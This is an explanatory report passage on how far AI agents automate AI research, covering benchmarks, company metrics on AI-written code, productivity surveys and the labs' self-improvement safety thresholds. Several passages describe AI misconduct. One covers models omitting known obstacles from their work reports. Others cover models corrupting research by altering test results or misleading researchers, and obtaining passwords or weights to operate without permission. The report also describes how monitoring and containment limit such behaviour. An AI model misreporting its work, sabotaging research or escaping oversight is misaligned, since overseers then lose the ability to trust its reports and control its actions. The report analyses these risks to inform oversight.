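With the score available, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, close to expert level, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four of the problems, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had access to the score, but the result is consistent with the other studies. Without a score, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5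 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

A missing score can't be the only reason for the two rejections, because halving a model's efficiency is a much smaller effect than failing to answer the question. The TasteVal agents knew what they had to produce even with the score hidden, while agents working on the NeurIPS questions also had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

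Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' submissions on the scored problems. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, and the same was true of the human submissions. On problems like these, choosing and combining known methods well is enough to match an expert.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of smaller decisions in real research. The company searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred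 Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

The 64% comes only from cases where the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If every research decision fell into one of these two groups, more than two-thirds would have to be bad choices for a model with these two scores to beat the researcher overall.

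The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful because the cases stayed the same. With 129 cases, though, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. A Claude model judging other Claude models may also favour proposals that resemble its own. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the judge could only predict their results.

Judgements of untested ideas can be badly wrong. Si and colleagues found that experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) therefore ran every experiment that its agents proposed. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers, proposed five small follow-up experiments at a time, and ranked them before seeing any results.

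Three language models acting as auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. So current agents can produce many worthwhile ideas. But Kanke found no evidence that an agent's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it wrote down first. This is a problem for autonomous research because each experiment uses computing power that could have gone to another. The auditors may, however, have missed what an experienced researcher would value.

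### Where research has a cheap test

The table draws on the experiments described so far to show how a laboratory could check different parts of the work of building a successor.

| Part of the work | How to check it | Cost and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Time it and compare the outputs | Minutes; reliable on the hardware tested |
| A higher score on a known ability | Run a benchmark | Minutes to hours; reliable if the questions stay hidden |
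| Whether a gain is real or luck | Repeat the run with new random settings | A few times the cost of the run |
| Whether a method works at frontier scale | Train a large model | Weeks or months, perhaps with one attempt |
| Whether a question is worth pursuing | Expert judgement, then later results | Months or years; experts disagree |
| Whether a successor has unknown faults | No complete test exists | A clean result can be wrong |

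An agent may not use a test even when it is easy to run. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This should be easy to correct, since a scaffold can require repeat runs, but there is no similar rule for choosing which question to ask.

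How much this limits self-improvement depends on what AI progress consists of. Anthropic argues that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents are already good at this. If that is right, people could set a few directions while agents do nearly everything else. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. But even incremental work at frontier scale requires choosing which few ideas get a large run, and the evidence for agents' judgement is weakest for such choices.

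Checkable goals also affect what kind of successor an agent would build. Developers can use a reliable score as a training reward, so skills with one tend to improve fastest. An agent can train its successor to write faster code by rewarding it for code that runs faster. But to teach it when to abandon a research project, the agent would need many long projects and a trustworthy judge of each decision.

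Safety research has the same difficulty, with worse consequences. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research contains vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even without intending to deceive, agents could therefore make a convincing case that a successor is safe, with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after days of autonomous work. Each test of a fix would then take days instead of half an hour, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

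## What AI companies report about their own use of AI in research

In the experiments described so far, agents worked for a few hours or days on tasks that researchers had set up. AI companies use agents every day to build actual successors, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published figures on how much of that work the agents do. Most of the figures count activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time, and few measure how much faster models improve as a result.

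### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the codebase its products and research run on. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure includes only lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and ordinary programs generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude.

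A high share of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean faster work. If an engineer decides exactly what a function should do and has Claude write the code, the share rises even if the function takes just as long to finish. In June 2025, Google said AI wrote over 30% of its code, but chief executive Sundar Pichai estimated that engineers had become only about 10% more productive, according to The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Says AI Boosts Google Engineers' Productivity by 10%*. Google based the estimate on the time engineers saved each week.

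Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such fixes make the company's service more reliable, but they probably do little to speed up development of the next model.

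Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on the quality of this code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer would have missed the rest, and people can't read eight times as much code with the same care. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck.

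### Anthropic's automation index

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

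Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that at AL5, the system would also have to find the problem and deploy the solution without a person. Anthropic found no area of its research at that level.

The company compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It noted in its September post that its own models had made the ratings. A model that rates work from written records can only judge what people wrote down. If a researcher thinks about a problem for two days and then gives Claude a one-line instruction, the records might make it look as if Claude did nearly everything.

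The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the threshold for AL4 lies. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have raised them all to AL4 within months. Another modest improvement might raise far more tasks to AL4, or hardly any.

If 26% of the work used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, the same staff could do 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much work. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervising agents takes time.

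It isn't clear how closely people can supervise the agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors check their actions and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Beyond those 50, human oversight depends mainly on the researchers who gave the agents their tasks.

### OpenAI's research intern

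On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research under human direction and can handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal (Fortune, 2026).

The definition doesn't include a success rate, and it allows people to help. Even on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, rather than a few days, more than half of the agents' successes in the six months before the announcement needed at least one human intervention. The name "intern" is reasonable, since human interns need help too, but an agent building a successor alone would have nobody to correct it.

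OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts how long agents run: for every eight hours that people work, agents run for about 25 hours in total, often several at once. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that the figure may sound like three extra researchers for each person. But an agent that spends an afternoon chasing a bug that doesn't exist adds as much to the total as one that spends it fixing a real bug. The figure can also understate the agents' contribution, since they usually work faster than people.

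AI use is growing quickly but unevenly. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, and a member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. An average across the organisation is therefore a poor guide to how most of its members work.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All six grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their text. Measuring text could miss some of the agents' influence, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while a training program takes thousands of lines. Agents could also shape plans through the analyses they write. Still, OpenAI states that people set its research priorities,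 judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. One team has stopped holding help sessions. Agents therefore seem to have taken over a good deal of troubleshooting, which used to delay experiments. This is some of the best evidence that agents help, because the number of requests was not a target.

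### Google's figures and its founders' claims

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Pichai's full wording, "AI-generated and approved by engineers".

The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model, gives a better idea of how much work people still do. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises its figures. AI writes more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but engineers left only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. The article adds that about 88% of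 changes still needed human editing, a figure apparently obtained by subtracting the 11.9% from 100%.

DeepMind also tracks how fast its models improve on an index of 92 benchmarks. They gained 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 afterwards, a rise of about 30% that is not statistically significant. Argon did better than the trend predicted, which the company attributes to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI. The company also surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists.

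Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". This is the most sceptical official statement from the three companies, and Google has little commercial reason to play down its progress. But a few months of data can't rule out a modest acceleration, and the 30% rise, if it is real, would take longer to distinguish from chance.

Google's leaders have described the company's progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI) in different tones. In October, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Later that month, Pichai said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes both. Brin was describing the start of the process and Pichai its end. Both described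 researchers and models working together, and neither claimed that Gemini could design its successor alone.

Pichai also called the 75% figure "meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch. Anthropic's 80% has the same problem, since there is no good way to say who wrote a line that people and agents have repeatedly edited. Pichai considered a one-third drop in rollbacks, in which engineers undo a faulty code change, a better sign of progress. Fewer rollbacks suggest that the extra code isn't simply worse, though engineers only roll back changes when someone notices a fault.

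### From more code to better models

A new idea has to pass through many steps before it improves a frontier model. OpenAI lists designing the improvement, writing tests to judge it, building the software to try it at scale, catching bugs during training, and adding it to the main training run. Failure at any step can delay the rest.

The table shows how quickly the gain from an eightfold increase in code can shrink in such a process. Only the first number comes from Anthropic, and the rest are invented for illustration.

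| What the team gets more of | Assumption | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged code | As Anthropic reports | 8 times |
| Working features | AI uses twice as many lines for the same feature | 4 times |
| Features the research needed | Half of the features are extras nobody would have paid a person to write | 2 times |
| Finished research projects | Coding used to take 40% of each project, and nothing else speeds up | 1.25 times |
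| Research progress | Some projects duplicate others, with λ = 0.7 in the growth model | 1.17 times |

The overall gain would be much larger under more favourable assumptions. If coding had taken 80% of each project, for instance, the team would finish about 1.67 times as many projects. The decline in requests for help at OpenAI suggests that agents also speed up the other steps to some extent. Without information about every step, the eightfold figure is compatible with either a small or a large effect on progress.

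Counting experiments measures research more directly, but it has similar problems. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown considerably since 2025. If the number of chips and the number of experiments both double, agents may have contributed nothing to the increase. Running twice as many experiments on the same chips halves the average computing power for each one, and results from smaller runs are less likely to hold for a frontier model. A careful repeat of an earlier result also counts the same as a new idea.

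OpenAI gave some evidence that its researchers already had more experiments planned than it could run. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to models of that class for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. When chips are this scarce, an agent that proposes twice as many experiments mostly adds to the backlog unless it also helps researchers choose better experiments.

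Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if people kept setting the direction, because each person could direct far more projects than before. Directing more projects would speed up research if each takes little time to direct and they don't compete for the same chips or reviewers. The second condition may not hold, since Anthropic reports having far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

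### Asking people how much faster they work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

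*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR of how AI affects developers' speed. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

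The trial doesn't show that AI slows today's researchers, because the tools dated from early 2025 and developers who know a project well have the least to gain from them. Its more lasting finding is that people can be wrong even about whether AI helped or hurt. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but felt as if it had taken 80, so the developers overestimated the effect of AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold, but nobody knows whether the error is the same for stronger tools and different work.

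METR then began a larger trial with newer tools as part of its work on measuring research acceleration (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). AI now cut working time by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, so the trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI than in early 2025, but that the trial's design could no longer measure how much.

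AI companies would face the same difficulty in running such a trial. As their researchers rely more on agents, fewer will agree to work without them, and the company would lose more while they did. Asking researchers to imagine working without AI is easier, but their answers become less reliable as they forget what that was like.

In October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reports. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

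METR's own central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The two figures have different baselines, because Anthropic's staff already used some AI in the earlier period. An error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would only reduce the 12 to about 8. The rest of the gap must come from larger errors, the different baselines, or work that helps individuals without speeding up the next model.

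Surveys can also err in the other direction. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the company had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed response options. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of corrections Anthropic was expected to make, also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. A company that asks only whether a model can replace a researcher could miss how much faster its existing researchers have become.

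### The dispute over OpenAI's task data

The success rate of agents on real research tasks is more informative than how much code they write or how long they run. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge the outcomes of its researchers' requests and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. It reports that success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July 2026.

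In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's figures on real research tasks as flat. His reading seriously challenges the idea that research is accelerating by itself. If models had been improving rapidly at the work that produces their successors, they should have succeeded more often on OpenAI's own tasks. OpenAI's description is also consistent with little or no improvement in some groups.

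But the success rate could stay flat while agents improve, if researchers give them harder work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy four-hour tasks and 40% of difficult four-hour tasks, and a quarter of its tasks are difficult. Its overall success rate is 70%. A better agent then succeeds at 90% and 55%, but researchers now give it difficult tasks half the time. The overall rate rises only to 72.5%, even though the new agent is much better at both kinds. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, and sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this.

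Other changes could make agents look better than they are. Researchers learn which tasks to hand over and how to describe them, so the success rate could rise without any improvement in the model. The figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and in research those may be the most important ones. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by giving each new model the same past research tasks and having people grade some of the results.

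OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its usage figures, but it says the figures fit the impression of many of its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research. METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with such impressions, though the drop in requests for technical help doesn't depend on them.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to prepare for automated research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, which the think tank IFP wrote after the letter, concludes that rapid progress towards full automation has empirical support, but that the resulting acceleration is much less well understood. The companies' figures fit that assessment. They are good evidence that agents do far more of the work than a year earlier, but much weaker evidence about how much sooner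 a successor will arrive.

### What outsiders cannot check

In an October 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that neither frontier laboratories nor the leading hardware vendors systematically report what share of AI research AI systems do, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas generated by AI.

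Anthropic's index covers part of the first gap, but no other company publishes a directly comparable figure. Readers therefore can't check a rise at Anthropic, or the ratings its own models produced, against competitors' figures.

Computing power is AI companies' scarcest resource, so how much of it agents control would show whether companies trust them with it. Anthropic reports that in one week in July, about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research went to safety work, compared with about 6% of the computing power for all AI research. Without the total for AI-driven research, these percentages don't show how much computing power agents control.

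The third matters most for bootstrapping. A company could in principle record who first proposed each change that improved its latest model, how many experiments the change took, and how much the model gained. This would be hard because people and agents develop ideas together and improvements interact, but even a rough account would be better evidence than a count of code.

Outsiders also can't test the models that companies use internally before release. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from unreleased models show progress has sped up beyond a one-time jump with Mythos. He thinks public models alone could support the view that this jump was the only speedup. If he is right, people who rely on public tests will notice an acceleration months after it begins.

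METR's investigation of Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually close look, but only METR saw most of the evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for speeding up their own work, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

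His reason is plausible, since an account of what speeds up research would help anyone who wants to speed up their own. It applies less well to totals, such as the share of computing power that agents direct, because readers could learn little about technique from them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, which the redactions also make harder to judge. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and data.

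Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees get. The evaluators could then check the index against the underlying work records. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval.

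## Formal assessments of self-improvement capability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a safety policy that sets capability thresholds in advance and requires stronger precautions for models that reach them. OpenAI's lower threshold for AI research is based on how useful a model is to researchers, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold based on how much faster AI progresses. A model could therefore reach one company's threshold but not another's.

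### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very good assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer.

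A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts as evidence either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This faster pace, about four weeks per generation, would have to last for several months.

The growth model roughly shows the gap between the two levels. If every researcher's assistant could do all of the researcher's work, research effort would double, and with λ = 0.7 progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. If the assistant only halved the time spent on coding, and coding took up 40% of each project, progress would be about 1.17 times as fast. A fivefold acceleration would require about ten times the research effort, assuming a shortage of chips for experiments didn't slow progress.

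A model rated High therefore can't necessarily build its successor, and a company that has one could progress only slightly faster than before. A Critical rating is close to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards full recursive self-improvement but does not know how to achieve it safely.

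### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a more economical one, on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, rates Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. In July, OpenAI had rated all three models in the earlier GPT-5.6 family, Sol, Terra and Luna, below High (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI calls Astra the first High model it has released externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

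The company used five tests. The table follows the descriptions thezvi quotes from the system card. The last column gives the main question a good result would leave unanswered.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | Would the model notice a failure by itself? |
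| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output | Does the whole training run get faster? |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time | Does the method work on large models? |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained language model at one task, with fixed time and computing power | Can it improve many abilities without harming others? |
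| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and predict unseen examples | Can it find a problem worth solving? |

The debugging test is the closest to daily work at OpenAI because it uses real failures. It is still easier than finding a fault in the middle of a project, since the model is told from the start that something went wrong. Many failed experiments don't crash. A program may read an outdated data file, run to the end and produce a believable number, and the researcher won't find the error unless someone checks.

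The programs in KernelGen, called kernels, carry out the basic calculations of training and run so many times that even small gains in speed can be valuable. But a kernel's share of training time limits how much a faster version can shorten the whole run (Amdahl's law). Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 10% of training time shortens the run by only 5%.

thezvi calls the new NanoGPT score "a huge jump" and sees it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly helpful to very helpful at a task. The result supports the High rating, since faster training lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting program, as Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up and Karpathy's 11% saving show.

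PostTrainBench Lite is a shortened version of a post-training benchmark. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% of the gap to the developers' own models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High, so skill at training small models was evidently not enough for a High rating.

The five tests cover building, running and analysing experiments, and to some extent designing them, but OpenAI supplies the goal in each, so the model never has to choose a research question. That limitation doesn't invalidate a High rating, because a mid-career research engineer also works on goals that other people set. But it makes the tests poor evidence about the Critical level, at which AI would have to do the whole job.

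OpenAI has no formula for converting the scores into the rating. The tests measure what a model can do alone on a prepared task, while OpenAI defines High by how much a researcher gets done with the model's help. A model could win a machine learning competition and still be a poor assistant if it took hours to explain its work to colleagues. OpenAI therefore has to judge whether the scores together show that the model would help as much as giving every researcher a good research engineer.

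OpenAI has also changed its tests over time. In December 2025, it assessed GPT-5.2 with four: OpenAI PRs, in which models had to reproduce code changes by the company's staff; PaperBench, in which they had to replicate published research; OPQA, which contained problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects; and MLE-Bench. Only MLE-Bench is still in use, in a revised form. Developers need new tests when the old ones become too easy, but the change makes it hard to track progress towards High over the past year.

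### The narrow gap between the two models

Astra and Sol are closer on some tests than their different ratings suggest. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Sol scores within half a point of Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two are also very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although thezvi notes that they differ substantially on several other tests.

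For some research, a weaker, cheaper model may be the better choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Astra solves 80% of kernel problems and Sol solves 70% at a third of the price. If attempts are independent and an automatic test can pick out a working answer, at least one of three attempts by Sol will succeed about 97% of the time, for the same money as one attempt by Astra. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, which would reduce the advantage. Even so, a company could speed up its research considerably with many copies of a model below High.

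Extra attempts help much less when nobody can tell the good answer from the bad ones. A researcher who asks three copies of Sol why a training run became unstable may get three plausible explanations and then have to test each one. Astra's advantage should therefore be greater on work where answers are hard to test.

### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic uses a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI itself, as its main yardstick. Its 2025 safety policy measured the pace by growth in effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency). The company estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, on average, between early 2018 and early 2024. At twice the pace, a single year would bring two years of growth:

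35² ≈ 1,200-fold

Anthropic rounded this to 1,000-fold. At 1.3 times the old pace, effective compute would grow about 100-fold in a year (35^1.3), almost three times as much as before, but progress would still be well below the threshold.

A doubling in the pace of progress takes time to detect. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and individual models land about three points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, a model released two months later should be only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. The difference would reach 7.5 points, which would be difficult to dismiss, only after the company had been building successors at the faster pace for six months.

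The cause of faster progress is harder to establish than its pace. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That matches the pace in the yardstick, but the estimate has a different baseline and doesn't show that AI caused the doubling. For example, a company's yearly gain on an index might rise from 10 points to 20. If extra chips explain six of the additional points, AI can account for at most four, a speed-up of at most 1.4-fold.

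Catching up with a competitor can also look like acceleration. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, but Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is now roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi sees at least some chance that this catch-up, together with greater resources and a shift in focus, changed Anthropic's trend line. If so, Anthropic's pace should now fall back towards the industry's. If it stays high, that would suggest another cause, which could still be more chips.

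The March staff survey is also inconclusive. With λ = 0.7, doubling the pace of progress requires about 2.7 times the research effort. The fourfold gain that researchers reported is more than that, but correcting it for the error in METR's 2025 trial would reduce it to about the required level. Both the reported and corrected gains describe personal productivity, so the real effect on progress was probably smaller.

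### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for accelerating AI development and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration threshold if it makes AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024 (for example, twice as fast). It reaches the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost as the team.

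The figures in the company's report on Gemini 4 Argon are well short of both. The pace of improvement had risen by about 30%, which could be due to chance, and engineers left only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent. Coding is one of the easiest parts of AI research to automate, so the share of a team's total work left entirely to agents is probably lower.

Separating the automation and acceleration thresholds is useful because either can be reached first. AI could double the pace of research while people still chose every project, or it could replace a whole team and work no faster than the team did. Bootstrapping more autonomous successors depends more on automation, while acceleration has more effect on how much time people have to notice a problem and respond.

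### What follows from crossing a threshold

The table compares the policies as the companies published them in 2025. RAND's scale for the security of model weights has five levels. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 should stop most attacks by leading states.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research engineer's help for every researcher | Fully automated AI research | High: strong security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
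| Anthropic | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Two average years of progress in one | Lower: protection against most criminal groups, and a written case that misaligned goals pose little risk. Higher: stronger security still |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster, for example twofold | Replaces any Google AI research team at similar cost | RAND levels 3 and 4 |

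Security against theft comes first in all three policies because anyone who stole the weights could use the model to speed up a rival programme without the developer's safeguards. Such security does not address what the model itself might do while it works on a successor.

OpenAI describes two dangers in its GPT-6.2 assessment, as quoted by thezvi. A model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for instance by changing test results, writing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. It could also obtain passwords or model weights and operate without permission. Corrupted research is harder to catch because it can look like ordinary work and cause no harm until the company trains a later model on it.

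The same assessment also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method beat the old one, but doesn't mention that the old method's run crashed before finishing. The team might then use the worse method for its next model, even if the agent didn't intend sabotage.

It is hard to tell which safeguards the self-improvement rating has added, because GPT-6 Astra, released in September without a High rating for self-improvement, had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all its tool use, alerts to people who can stop a job, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI expanded the monitoring and strengthened containment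 of internal training and testing. thezvi gives OpenAI some credit for these measures but doubts that they would be enough when it mattered most.

The assessments' timing is also a weakness. A company can keep a dangerous cyber tool from the public until it has finished testing, but a model can start speeding up research as soon as the company's own staff use it. An assessment published on release day may therefore describe an effect that began weeks or months earlier. For self-improvement, the decision whether to use the model in the company's own research matters more than the decision whether to release it.

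### Developers as their own examiners

Each developer writes its own thresholds, picks the tests and decides whether its model has passed. A High rating brings extra costs and scrutiny, so a company has a reason to find its models just below the line, though it may also want to advertise how capable they are. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra High counts in its favour, and thezvi praises the company for admitting it. Sol's rating is more important to check because Sol is close to the threshold, where a developer has the most room to choose the rating that suits it.

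Self-improvement gets less outside testing than other dangers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 assessment had a section on external evaluations of cyber capabilities, but its self-improvement section covered only the four tests above. For GPT-6.2, thezvi mentions outside evaluations of biological and cyber capabilities, but mentions only OpenAI's results and Epoch's general index for self-improvement.

OpenAI's biological tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. They may have disagreed because they used different tests, so neither was necessarily wrong. But if OpenAI had relied on its tests alone, readers would have had no reason to suspect that the model had improved much more.

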